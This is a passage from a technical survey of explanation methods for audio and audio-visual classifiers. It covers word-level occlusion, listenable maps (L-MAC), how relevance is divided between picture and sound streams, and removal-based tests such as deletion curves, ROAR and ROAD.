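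The drum test favours audioLIME because the shortcut was one of the sources it could switch off. Haunschmid and colleagues mention a genre classifier whose success partly depended on frequencies below 20 hertz, which people can't hear. Source separation could spread such a shortcut across several instruments, and listeners wouldn't hear it when the result was played. SLIME's frequency version could do better here because it can hide those frequencies directly. The best unit depends on what the classifier has learned, which nobody knows beforehand, so it makes sense to try more than one.

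Other tests of LIME on sound have been less encouraging. *On the Veracity of Local Model Agnostic Explanations* (2021) uses adversarial examples, which are recordings with small changes made deliberately so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. The researchers knew where the changes were, so they could check whether LIME marked them. It didn't always, and they concluded that it is still unclear whether such explanations are useful or misleading.

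### Spoken words

For speech, the natural unit to score is often a word. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues, 2023) uses speech recognition to find where each word starts and ends. It then applies occlusion to words instead of image squares, setting the samples of one word at a time to 0 and recording how much the probability of the class drops.

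One of their examples is the command "Turn up the bedroom heat". The classifier correctly identified an action, an object and a location, and each of these answers has its own map:

| Answer | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

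Pastor and colleagues consider this explanation plausible because the highest score in each row belongs to the word a person would choose. Some of the other scores are less expected. For the action, "the" counts slightly more than "turn", and hiding "heat" lowers the probability of the location by 0.323 even though "bedroom" is still there.

Occlusion counts joint effects more than once, so the scores for the location add up to 1.415, even though a probability can't fall by more than 1. The classifier still gave the object "heat" a probability of at least 0.31 when that word was silenced. It may have guessed the object from the other words, or the cut may have left part of the word audible.

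A recording also contains information that no single word carries, such as the speaker's pitch and speed. To measure the effect of such features, Pastor and colleagues changed the pitch of the whole recording, sped it up, slowed it down, or added echo or background noise. They then subtracted the average new probability from the original one. In the bedroom example, noise reduced the probabilities of the three answers by 0.54, 0.86 and 0.97. Echo reduced the action's probability by 0.74 but did not change the object's, and changing the pitch had almost no effect on any of the three.

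These scores are useful, but they measure something different from word scores. The high score for noise means that the classifier stops working well when someone adds noise. It doesn't show that the classifier used noise as evidence, since the original recording had none of the added noise. The size of the score also depends on how much noise the researchers chose to add.

To test the word scores, Pastor and colleagues removed the highest-scoring words, or kept only those words, and compared the change in probability with that for random scores. For emotion recognition they used acted conversations. The table gives the results for the action in English commands and for emotions:

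| Task | Removing top words (higher is better) | Removing random words | Keeping top words (lower is better) | Keeping random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action in a command | 0.619 | 0.294 | 0.158 | 0.474 |
| Speaker's emotion | 0.508 | 0.273 | 0.311 | 0.450 |

Word scores beat random ones in both tasks, but the test is fairly easy for them because it silences words, which is also how the method scores them. It ranks each word by how much the classifier's output drops when that word is silenced. When only the top words remain, the advantage is smaller for emotions, which makes sense if the model also uses the tone of voice across a whole sentence.

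### Explanations that people can hear

People may prefer to hear what a classifier relied on in a recording. According to *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026), many audio explanations are still pictures or lists of numbers. The paper also reports that the AudioMNIST researchers later proposed audible heat maps, arguing that explanations of sound may be easier to interpret if they can be heard.

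Turning a spectrogram map into sound is harder than colouring a picture. A mel spectrogram groups frequencies into bands, and software can't recover the original frequencies from those bands. An ordinary (linear) spectrogram keeps the frequencies separate but usually records only each wave's strength. Rebuilding a waveform also requires each wave's phase, which describes where its peaks fall in time.

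Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, address both problems with a method called L-MAC. It trains a second network, the decoder, to produce masks for a classifier whose weights stay fixed:

1. The software calculates a linear spectrogram X of the recording and stores the phase. It converts X to a mel spectrogram for the classifier.
2. The classifier predicts a class y. The decoder receives the internal values from the classifier's four deepest levels.
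3. The decoder produces a mask M for the linear spectrogram, with values close to 1 for cells to keep and 0 for cells to remove.
4. The software multiplies X by M, adds the original phase and converts the result back to sound.

During training, the software also runs the classifier on the kept part, M · X, and on the removed part, (1 − M) · X. It adjusts the decoder to minimise

−λ_in · log p(y | M · X) + λ_out · log p(y | (1 − M) · X) + R(M)

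The first term rewards masks whose kept part makes the classifier confident in its original prediction, and the second rewards masks whose removed part makes it less confident. R(M) favours small masks, and the λ values set the balance between the terms. The class y is the classifier's prediction, even when it is wrong, because the mask is meant to explain the classifier's decision.

Once trained, the decoder needs only one run for each new recording. But it can only turn cells up or down. If a dog and a passing car share a cell, keeping the cell keeps both sounds. The stored phase also comes from the mixture. Some of the car may therefore remain in the explanation for "dog" even if the classifier did not use it.

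### Was L-MAC trained for its own test?

Paissan and colleagues tested L-MAC on ESC-50, a dataset of 50 kinds of environmental sound, with background noise added. The average increase is the percentage of recordings for which the classifier is more confident on only the kept part than on the whole recording. The average drop measures how much confidence it loses on only the kept part. The last two columns show how often the kept part gives the same prediction, and how much the class's output falls when the classifier receives only the removed part.

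| Method | Average increase (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | Same prediction (higher is better) | Fall without kept part (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 15.79 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 15.45 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| SHAP | 0.00 | 15.79 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.50 | 10.11 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| L-MAC | 36.25 | 1.15 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

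The average increase is 36.25 for L-MAC and 8.50 for Grad-CAM, but L-MAC's decoder was trained on nearly the quantity this score measures, while Grad-CAM has no such training. The first term of L-MAC's training formula raises the classifier's confidence on the kept part, and the first three columns all depend on that confidence. The second term lowers confidence on the removed part, which is close to what the last column measures. L-MAC's lead is much smaller in that column, at 0.20 against 0.17.

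The scores carry some information because Paissan and colleagues used different recordings for training and testing, which shows that the decoder had learned to find parts of new recordings that preserve the prediction. But a network trained to raise another network's confidence may also learn to exploit that network's weaknesses, as happened with the mask that added swirls to a cup. High confidence on the kept part doesn't rule this out.

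L-MAC also did best on mixtures of two recordings, with an average increase of 60.63 compared with 14.12 for Grad-CAM. These figures shouldn't be compared with those in the table, because the software seems to have averaged the results differently in the two tests. The map's complexity score exactly doubled for integrated gradients, from 5.11 to 10.22, and roughly doubled for most of the other methods. Comparisons between methods within one test are safer.

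In another check, Paissan and colleagues used a measure that the decoder was not trained on. They removed the cells that L-MAC ranked highest and trained a new classifier on what remained. Its accuracy fell faster than after random removal, so the masks tend to mark cells with useful information about the class. This doesn't prove that the original classifier used that information.

They also replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer. L-MAC's maps changed, while Grad-CAM's stayed nearly the same. This is evidence against Grad-CAM, but weaker evidence for L-MAC, whose decoder takes the classifier's internal values as input. Scrambling those values should change the decoder's output whether or not the original mask was faithful.

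### What listeners preferred

In Paissan and colleagues' user study, fifteen people listened to explanations of nine recordings and rated each explanation from 0 to 100. They were asked to judge how well it matched the part of the recording that belonged to the predicted class, and to consider its sound quality. Paissan and colleagues compared their method with Listen-to-Interpret (L2I), a 2022 method that divides a spectrogram into recurring patterns and trains a decoder to choose among them.

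| Method | Four recordings from L2I's website | Five new mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| L2I | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| L-MAC | 59.13 | 64.00 |
| L-MAC with selective fine-tuning | 63.7 | 67.2 |

The ratings measure plausibility, because the listeners knew the predicted class but not which sounds the classifier had relied on. If the classifier had relied on a background hum, a faithful explanation would have included the hum and probably received a low rating.

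Fine-tuning adds a training term that pulls the sound the mask keeps closer to the original spectrogram, or to the version without added noise if there is one. The result sounds better partly because training now rewards resemblance to the original sound. To limit the damage to faithfulness, Paissan and colleagues apply the term only when the mask already resembles its target.

Even so, the fine-tuned version in the table had an average increase of 45.87 on mixtures, compared with 60.63 without fine-tuning, though listeners preferred it. The version without fine-tuning may be the better choice for checking a classifier for shortcuts.

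### Later versions of L-MAC

*Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (2024) extends L-MAC to classifiers that have no fixed list of classes and instead measure how well a recording matches any written description, called a prompt. For a recording of a cat with a matching prompt, both the new method, LMAC-ZS, and Grad-CAM++ produced reasonable maps. With an unrelated prompt, the LMAC-ZS map became almost empty, while the Grad-CAM++ map hardly changed.

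An empty map is useful because it shows that the method found little to support the description. Rescaling the map to fill the colour range would hide this. But an empty map mostly repeats what the classifier's low matching score already shows. A harder test is whether the map marks the right part of a recording that fits two descriptions, such as one in which a cat and a dog make noise at the same time.

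In *LMAC-TD*, Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024) changed the decoder to produce the explanation's waveform directly, so it doesn't have to reuse the phase of the mixture. The decoder includes SepFormer, a transformer designed to separate overlapping sounds. They report that listeners in a user study rated the sound quality significantly higher than L-MAC's, and that the explanations were no less faithful.

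A decoder that produces the waveform directly could also add sound that wasn't in the recording, which a mask can't do because it only keeps or weakens what is there. For example, a separation network that has learned what clean barking sounds like might clean up the bark in its output, so that a listener hears a clearer bark than the classifier received. Running the classifier on the new waveform shows whether that waveform supports the prediction, but finding out whether anything was added requires comparing it with the original recording.

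## How is relevance divided between picture and sound?

A model that recognises events in videos with sound often has two branches, one for the frames and one for the soundtrack. Each branch turns its input into a list of numbers called features. The model joins the two lists and calculates the class scores from the combined list. The methods described so far can produce a relevance map for each input, but the two maps don't show how much of a class score came from the frames and how much from the soundtrack.

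### Dividing the score at the join

LRP divides the score between the streams automatically, because it treats the join as one more layer. Suppose the class score is 10. In the joined list of features, the two from sound contribute 6 and 3, and the two from the picture contribute 4 and −3. The basic rule sends a relevance of 9 back into the sound branch and 1 into the picture branch. Apart from what the biases absorb, the scores in the sound map then add up to 9 and those in the picture map to 1.

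These shares depend on how the method treats the −3. If the −3 is subtracted, sound's share is 90%. The z+ rule leaves it out and divides the 10 in the ratio 9 to 4, so sound gets 6.9 (69%) and the picture 3.1. Some methods add absolute values instead, which gives 9 for sound and 7 for the picture, so sound's share is 56%.

In *VADR* (Visual and Acoustic Discriminative Relevance), Taylor, Hiley and colleagues (2020) adapted established explanation methods to networks with a join of this kind, to find which stream contributed most and which parts of it mattered. The project's code page, DAIS ITA's *Visual & Acoustic Discriminative Relevance for Activity Recognition*, describes a network that joins the video network C3D to VGGish, a convolutional network for sound. A small classifier after the join identifies the activity. The clips come from the UCF101 classes that have soundtracks.

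VADR builds on Hiley and colleagues' method of isolating motion by subtracting the relevance map of a frozen clip. A follow-up paper, *Explainable Multimodal Activity Recognition for Interpretable Coalition Situational Understanding* (Hiley, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), instead filters the relevance to separate temporal from spatial information. Either step can remove more relevance from one stream than the other, so it is safer to calculate each stream's share first.

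Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding*, show such an explanation for a clip of a shooting. The software selected the picture as the more relevant stream, and the map marked the gunman but not a man walking past. They attribute the low relevance of the sound to the gunshots being heard out of context. This may be right, but they don't report testing it by running the clip without its soundtrack.

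### Why both maps can look equally strong

Software usually rescales each map to fill the colour range, so the two maps in the example look equally strong even though their shares are 9 and 1. A reader may conclude that the model relied on the picture as much as on the sound.

Using one colour scale for both maps creates a different problem, because the picture map would look faint even if both streams contributed equally. Sixteen frames of 224 × 224 pixels have about 803,000 pixels, while ten seconds of sound may have 128,000 spectrogram cells. If each stream supplied 5 of a class score of 10, the average pixel would score only about a sixth as much as the average cell. The clearest solution is to scale each map separately and print the shares beside them, for example "sound 9, picture 1, class score 10".

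In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) used VADR's calculation to find what percentage of a bird classification came from each of 112 concepts, such as the colour of the crown. They didn't need to correct for size, since each concept is a single number. Correcting for size with picture and sound would make the result depend on resolution, because doubling the width and height of the frames quadruples the number of pixels.

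Percentages alone can also mislead, since a stream can supply 90% of a score of 0.1. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) studies a model that predicts brain activity from films. Its brain maps show absolute contributions because a stream's percentage share can be calculated even for brain regions where the model predicts poorly.

### Silencing a stream

You can also measure a stream's contribution by removing it and recording how far the class score drops. With two streams, four runs are enough to calculate their Shapley values as well. The table gives the results for four small models. The joint effect is the score with both streams, minus the scores with each stream alone, plus the score with neither.

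| Model | Both | Sound only | Picture only | Neither | Drop without sound, without picture | Shapley values, sound and picture | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 9 and 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9, 1 | 9, 1 | 0 |
| Adds 5 and 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0 |
| Adds 9 and 9, capped at 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | −8 |
| Needs both, in step | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10, 10 | 5, 5 | 10 |

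Three of the models have the same Shapley values although they use the streams in very different ways. Silencing the capped model's streams one at a time makes both look unimportant, as with the two goldfish. The LRP result can depend on the rule used. If the network produces the cap as ReLU(s + p) − ReLU(s + p − 10), where s and p are the contributions of sound and picture, the basic rule assigns 0 to each stream and 10 to the bias, while the z+ rule assigns 5 to each stream.

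The three models differ in whether they report the joint effect of picture and sound. *PI-MLLM* (2026), which predicts how viewers feel about "oddly satisfying" videos, calculates this effect separately from the Shapley values of the two streams. It also learns to predict which stream contributes more, but its training target uses only the sizes of the Shapley values, so a stream that lowers the score counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount.

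The division of relevance between picture and sound also depends on which quantity is being divided. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) notes that Shapley values for streams usually divide a model's predictive performance. By that measure, a soundtrack that makes a model confident in a wrong answer would get a negative value, even though it contributed most of that answer's class score.

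In real data, picture and sound often carry overlapping information. The brain model, which also receives a transcript, kept 71% of its full performance with video alone and 76% with audio alone. Silencing a stream meant replacing its features with their average over the training data. Silencing video also required replacing copies of its features that entered the network at other points, because otherwise the model would still have received the picture.

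### Sound and lips in speech recognition

In *Dr. SHAP-AV*, Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026) compared silencing a stream with Shapley values on six speech recognisers that use both the speaker's voice and a video of the lips. When they removed the video from clear recordings, the number of wrong words hardly changed. When they removed the audio, errors in most of the models rose tenfold to a hundredfold or more. Errors rose less in the two models that had been trained to lip-read without audio. How far accuracy drops when a stream is silenced therefore depends partly on whether the model has learned to work without that stream.

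The Shapley calculation treats every audio and video feature as a player and the log-probability of each output token as the score. It sets missing features to 0 and uses 2,000 samples. A stream's share is the sum of the absolute Shapley values of its features, divided by the total for both streams. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) uses the same formula for audio and text.

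On clear recordings of TED talks, sound received 63% to 73% of the relevance for most of the models. Video received the rest, roughly a third, even though removing it had almost no effect. Both results can be correct if the lip movements mostly repeat information already in the voice.

Cappellazzo and colleagues then added a babble of voices with ten times the power of the speech. Sound's share fell to between 38% and 46% for most of the models, and they conclude that the models still rely too much on sound. This conclusion is less certain because the shares are computed from absolute values. If one audio feature raises a word's log-probability by 3 and another lowers it by 3, sound has no net effect but is credited with 6. Sampling errors also count as contributions, because the estimate for a feature with no effect is rarely exactly 0. Three of the models have equal numbers of audio and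 video features, so errors of similar size in both streams would pull their shares towards 50%. Signed totals would show whether the noisy sound was helping the models or confusing them.

The sound share of one recogniser, Auto-AVSR, stayed at about 57% however loud the noise was. The researchers attribute this to the fixed weights it uses to combine the sound and video streams. In the loudest noise, another recogniser, Whisper-Flamingo, had a sound share of about 40% on TED talks but 88% on BBC programmes. They suggest that its video branch, which had been tuned on the TED talks, worked poorly on the BBC material. This explanation is reasonable, but it fits poorly with their view that a model's architecture, rather than the dataset, determines the balance.

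### A network that learns where and when to look

Some networks produce maps as part of their normal operation. Chen, Hummel and colleagues, in *Where and When*, built a space-time attention network (STAN) that recognises events such as a dog barking or someone playing a violin. It works in five steps:

1. An image network and VGGish, both with fixed weights, extract features for each second of a clip.
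2. From the combined features, STAN calculates class activation maps for each second and turns them into a grid of weights between 0 and 1, the space attention.
3. In a similar way, it calculates one weight for each second, the time attention.
4. It multiplies the two, which gives a weight for every position at every second.
5. It multiplies the combined features by these weights and classifies the result.

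Using both picture and sound clearly improved accuracy on all three datasets. AVE has 28 kinds of event, LLP has 25, and AVR combines the two. The timing error is the average fraction of seconds in which the time attention, rounded to 0 or 1, doesn't match where people marked the sound. An error of 0.20 means a fifth of the seconds were wrong on average.

| Measure | AVE | LLP | AVR |
|---|---|---|---|
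| Accuracy, sound only | 74.4% | 81.8% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy, picture only | 79.4% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy, both | 91.8% | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Timing error, sound only | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Timing error, both | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Without rounding, the errors for the full network were 0.46, 0.40 and 0.37. A useless map that gave every second a weight of 0.5 would have an error of exactly 0.5, so the unrounded weights are only slightly better on AVE.

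Chen and colleagues tested whether the attention reflects what the network uses by adding noise to the features. Noise in features with weights above 0.5 changed the predictions much more than noise in those with weights below 0.5, and the difference was larger than in two competing networks. But the test's design favours this result. STAN multiplies each feature by its weight, and the weights stayed fixed during the test, so noise in a low-weight feature shrinks before it reaches the classifier.

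STAN's maps also don't divide the score between picture and sound. The network calculates its time attention from the sum of the audio and picture features, so a high weight at the fourth second could come from a bark or from the dog coming into view. Chen and colleagues nevertheless present the time attention as showing when the sounds occur.

### Evidence in the match between streams

Some models have to detect whether a voice is synchronized with lip movements. Like the model in the table that needs both streams, they rely on the relation between picture and sound. A picture map can mark the mouth and a sound map can mark a syllable, but both maps can look the same whether the mouth movement and the syllable coincide or are half a second apart. Shifting the soundtrack tests the relation more directly. It would leave the score of the model that adds 5 and 5 at 10, but lower the matching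 model's score to 0.

Maps for synchronisation models show where the useful cues are. *Audio-Visual Synchronisation in the wild* (2021) gives examples where attention falls on the parts that make or change a sound, such as hands, lips and a helicopter's rotor. *Synchformer* (2024) shows a clip whose 1.2-second offset the model estimated correctly. The audio scores have a single peak about 3.15 seconds into the clip, while the picture scores are less precise. The peak shows which sound helped, but the offset appears only in the model's output.

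*When Speech Meets Lips* (2026) plots the lag between speech and lip movements over time, along with how spread out the model's alignment is. The display is for teachers who assess second-language pronunciation. In a study with thirty participants, it made grading more consistent and the participants more confident. However, the lag comes from attention weights, so the study doesn't establish that the model based its assessment on the lag.

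Detectors of faked videos also use mismatches between voice and lips. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (2026) compares its detector with seven others that rely on how well sound and picture match. The detector's second output names the software that made the fake, a task sometimes called "attribution" in this field. Tests of relevance maps seem to be scarce for detectors that use both sound and picture, and Solopova and colleagues made their maps for detectors that don't use sound. A useful test would shift the soundtrack of a genuine clip during one sentence and check whether the relevance map marks that sentence.

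### Language models that watch and listen

Multimodal language models answer questions about a video in words. According to *From Senses to Decisions* (2026), they cut the clip into short time windows and place each window's video and audio tokens together in one long sequence. The two streams can mix in every attention layer, so there is no single point where they join and the relevance score can be divided.

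Studies of attention weights have reached conflicting conclusions about which stream these models use. *OmniZip* (2025) reports that audio tokens receive more attention than video tokens across the layers. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* that audio received 40–50% of the attention in the earliest layers of Qwen2.5-Omni but almost none in later layers, where attention to video rose to 20–40%. The results also depend on how attention is calculated. In *FastAV* (2026), attention rollout on another model shows a growing focus on early tokens, while the raw weights show no clear pattern.

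Selvakumar and colleagues therefore tested the streams directly, with 500 clips, half of which had a soundtrack from a different clip. They blocked attention from the generated words to the audio or video tokens in nine neighbouring layers at a time. A second language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed fairly well with human judgements.

On the ordinary clips, blocking either the audio or the video reduced the quality of the sound descriptions by only about 10%. On the clips with swapped soundtracks, blocking the audio reduced the quality by up to about 50%, while blocking the video in the last layers improved it by about 50%. The picture was therefore making the sound descriptions worse, which a share based on absolute values would hide. In one clip, a helicopter was visible but the soundtrack had only a crying baby and a child talking. The model described a "clear and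 distinct" helicopter sound, and its attention was on the helicopter in the picture.

These experiments are stronger evidence than attention weights because they change what the model can use. They may still underestimate a stream's influence, since information from the video or audio can also reach the answer through the question's tokens. Selvakumar and colleagues found similar results on other models, but they mainly studied sounds other than speech, so the picture may not dominate in conversations.

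The experiments show the effect of a whole stream, but not which video or audio tokens mattered. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) calculates Shapley values for parts of the video, the question and the possible answers, and finds that larger models built on language models tend to favour the text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) finds that scores for image and text tokens are biased if a method carries them over from one type to the other. It corrects this by comparing each token with the average for its own type, so that image patches and words can be ranked together. This removes what all tokens of a type share, so the scores are better suited to ranking tokens than to dividing up the total. The method was designed for images and text, and would need separate testing on video and sound.

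## How can a map be tested against the model?

Because nobody knows in advance which pixels a real network used, researchers have to test relevance maps indirectly. Removal tests take away the parts of the input that a map ranks highest and measure the effect on the model. Localisation tests compare the map with an object or event that a person has annotated. Many of the scores in the earlier sections came from these tests.

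### Deletion and insertion curves

*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) describes an early removal test called pixel flipping, which researchers first used on pictures of handwritten digits. The test changes pixels in order of relevance and records how the classifier's output falls. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) applies the idea to larger regions and scores a map higher if the output falls faster.

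Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE with a version that many later papers use:

1. Rank the pixels by their relevance.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a baseline, run the classifier and record the probability of the class.
3. Repeat with the next pixels until the whole picture is gone.
4. Plot the probability against the share of the picture removed and calculate the area under this deletion curve.

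A small area under the deletion curve is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion curve starts from the baseline and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area under it is good.

Suppose a photograph of a rooster has four equal parts: head, body, fence and sky. One map ranks them in that order and another ranks them in reverse.

| Share removed | Probability, head removed first | Probability, sky removed first |
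|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

To find the area, the software averages each pair of neighbouring probabilities, adds up the averages and multiplies the sum by the step of 0.25. The map that ranks the head first gets (0.70 + 0.30 + 0.075 + 0.025) × 0.25 = 0.275, and the other map gets 0.70.

Restoring the head first produces the same pictures as removing the sky first, in the opposite order. The better map's insertion area is therefore 0.70, and the difference between its two areas is 0.425. Trędowicz and colleagues used this kind of difference to compare methods for VideoMamba. The difference averages about 0 for random rankings, because every ranking is as likely as its reverse.

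These curves depend only on the order of the scores. In the two-pixel network, gradient times input gave (0, 2), occlusion (1, 2) and the Shapley values (0.5, 1.5). All three maps rank the second pixel higher, so the test removes it first. The class score then drops from 2 to 0 and stays there, which gives an area of 0.5. With the z+ map, the test removes the first pixel first, and the area is 1. The other three maps therefore do better than the z+ map on this test, but the test can't show whether the first pixel should score 0, 0.5 or 1.

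Xu, Plumbley and Wang (2026), in *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, describe two further weaknesses. In an earlier study of speaker recognition, the insertion curves of three methods almost coincided. Most scores in a typical map are also close to zero, so the later part of a curve removes pixels in practically random order. Their version drops the insertion test, ignores pixels below a threshold and gives more weight to early falls in accuracy. By this measure, Grad-CAM made better maps from the deepest layer of a speaker recognition network, and Layer-CAM made better ones from shallower layers.

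The threshold is a sensible change, but a tie between methods isn't a good reason to drop a test, since the methods may really be equally good. Putting more weight on early falls also makes the score depend more on how the classifier reacts to the first few gaps, and those gaps may disturb the classifier wherever they are.

### Retraining after removal

The main objection to removal tests is that masked inputs are unlike anything in the training data. A classifier that was not trained on photographs with grey patches may fail because of the patches, even if they cover nothing important.

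In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of the information the task requires, and the original network's accuracy fell mainly because the input was unfamiliar.

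Their answer is a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Make a relevance map for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of each picture's pixels with the average colour, and make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each version and measure its accuracy on test pictures altered in the same way.

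Lower accuracy indicates a better map. Hooker and colleagues checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which contained information about the class. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the useful features began to be removed.

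On photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than removing random pixels, and no better than an edge filter, which doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants of it did much better than random removal. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, measures how much they vary.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets, including some for a companion test that keeps the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares 8 methods at 5 levels of removal with 3 repetitions, which takes 120 runs. That was too many for ImageNet, so the paper reports ROAR only for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small pictures.

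Retraining also changes what the test measures. *GANMEX* notes that ROAR scores new networks, so it mainly indicates whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, and a faithful map marks the watermark. Once the watermark is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the horses themselves, so accuracy hardly falls and the map gets a poor score. If the images also contain genuine evidence of the class, ROAR is therefore a bad test of whether a map can expose a shortcut.

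### Information in the shape of the mask

A retrained network can also learn from the holes left by the removed pixels. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a network that must decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the hole is always on the object's side. The retrained network can infer the answer from the hole's position, and its accuracy stays high even though the object is gone.

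Rong and colleagues tested how much masks reveal by training a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without the pictures' colours. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, it classified almost 80% of the pictures correctly, compared with 85% for a network that received the full pictures. This makes the poor ROAR results for some methods hard to interpret, because accuracy can stay high when a mask's shape reveals the class.

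Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes harder to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

x = ⅙ · (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 · (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

Some of a missing pixel's neighbours may be missing too, so the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise replaced pixels by their exact averages.

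Replacing removed pixels with averages of their neighbours made the results much more consistent. The methods should rank similarly whether the most or the least relevant pixels are removed first. The rank correlation between these two tests was −0.01 with a fixed replacement colour and retraining, and 0.61 with neighbour averages. Neighbour averages also made retraining almost unnecessary. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were.

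ROAD therefore skips retraining and tests the original network, which answers the objection in *GANMEX*. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. But ROAD only partly solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because averaging works best for small gaps. If a rooster's whole head is removed, averaging fills the hole with a smooth patch that no real photograph would contain. The higher correlations show that the results depend less on the set-up, but they don't show that the results are correct.

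### Blurred maps get better scores

Both tests also tend to favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method, which did about as well once its maps were smoothed.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this on three image datasets. They blurred finished maps without using the network or the picture, so the blurring couldn't add information about the network. Blurring still improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81. Some of the gains were small, and Grad-CAM's results were mixed, probably because its maps are already smooth.

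The reason seems to be the shape of the removed area. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can work around scattered gaps much more easily than one large gap. Song and colleagues compared two kinds of random removal on photographs of birds, retraining the network each time:

| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered random pixels | Accuracy, one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
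| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Neither kind uses any knowledge of the network, but the rectangle looks far better. This casts doubt on part of Hooker and colleagues' ranking. They noticed that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so the shape of the masks may explain some of the difference.

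A map that scores better after blurring may really be better, though. If individual pixel scores are noisy, averaging neighbouring pixels can rank regions more accurately, just as averaging repeated measurements can reduce error. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth the maps are alongside their scores, so that readers can at least compare methods with similar masks.

### When a test and a method share a baseline

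A removal test favours methods that use the same baseline. If a deletion test uses the same baseline and regions as occlusion, its first step repeats the measurement that produced the map. Both can also miss a feature that the classifier uses. With a black baseline, for example, replacing a cat's black fur leaves the image unchanged, so occlusion gives the fur a score of 0 and the deletion test also shows no effect.

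A recent test for machine sounds has this problem. In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) studied a network that gives an anomaly score to recordings of machines such as fans and gearboxes. They divided the spectrogram into five bands, each 1,600 hertz wide, and averaged the relevance in each. They then set one band at a time to zero and measured how much the anomaly score changed. A faithful map should give the most relevance to the bands that change the score most, so they calculated the rank correlation between the bands' average relevance and the changes in score.

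| Method | Overall correlation | Lowest and highest for one type of machine |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 to 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 to 0.922 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 to 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 to 0.751 |

Buck and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion has an advantage in this test, because both occlusion and the test remove parts of the spectrogram. The order of the other three methods is more informative, but the only clear result among them is that Grad-CAM's results vary widely between machines. Some of the p-values are hard to reconcile with the correlations. One correlation of 0.595 has a p-value of 0.861, while another of 0.090 has a p-value of 0.000. The paper also describes the test in two ways, once with the network retrained after each removal and once with only the input changed.

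Machine sounds often have the most energy in the lowest band, and removing that band also harmed the network's performance most on the development data. A map that just copied the spectrogram's loudness might therefore score well. The comparison doesn't include such a map or a random one, so a correlation of about 0.5 is hard to judge.

### Localisation tests

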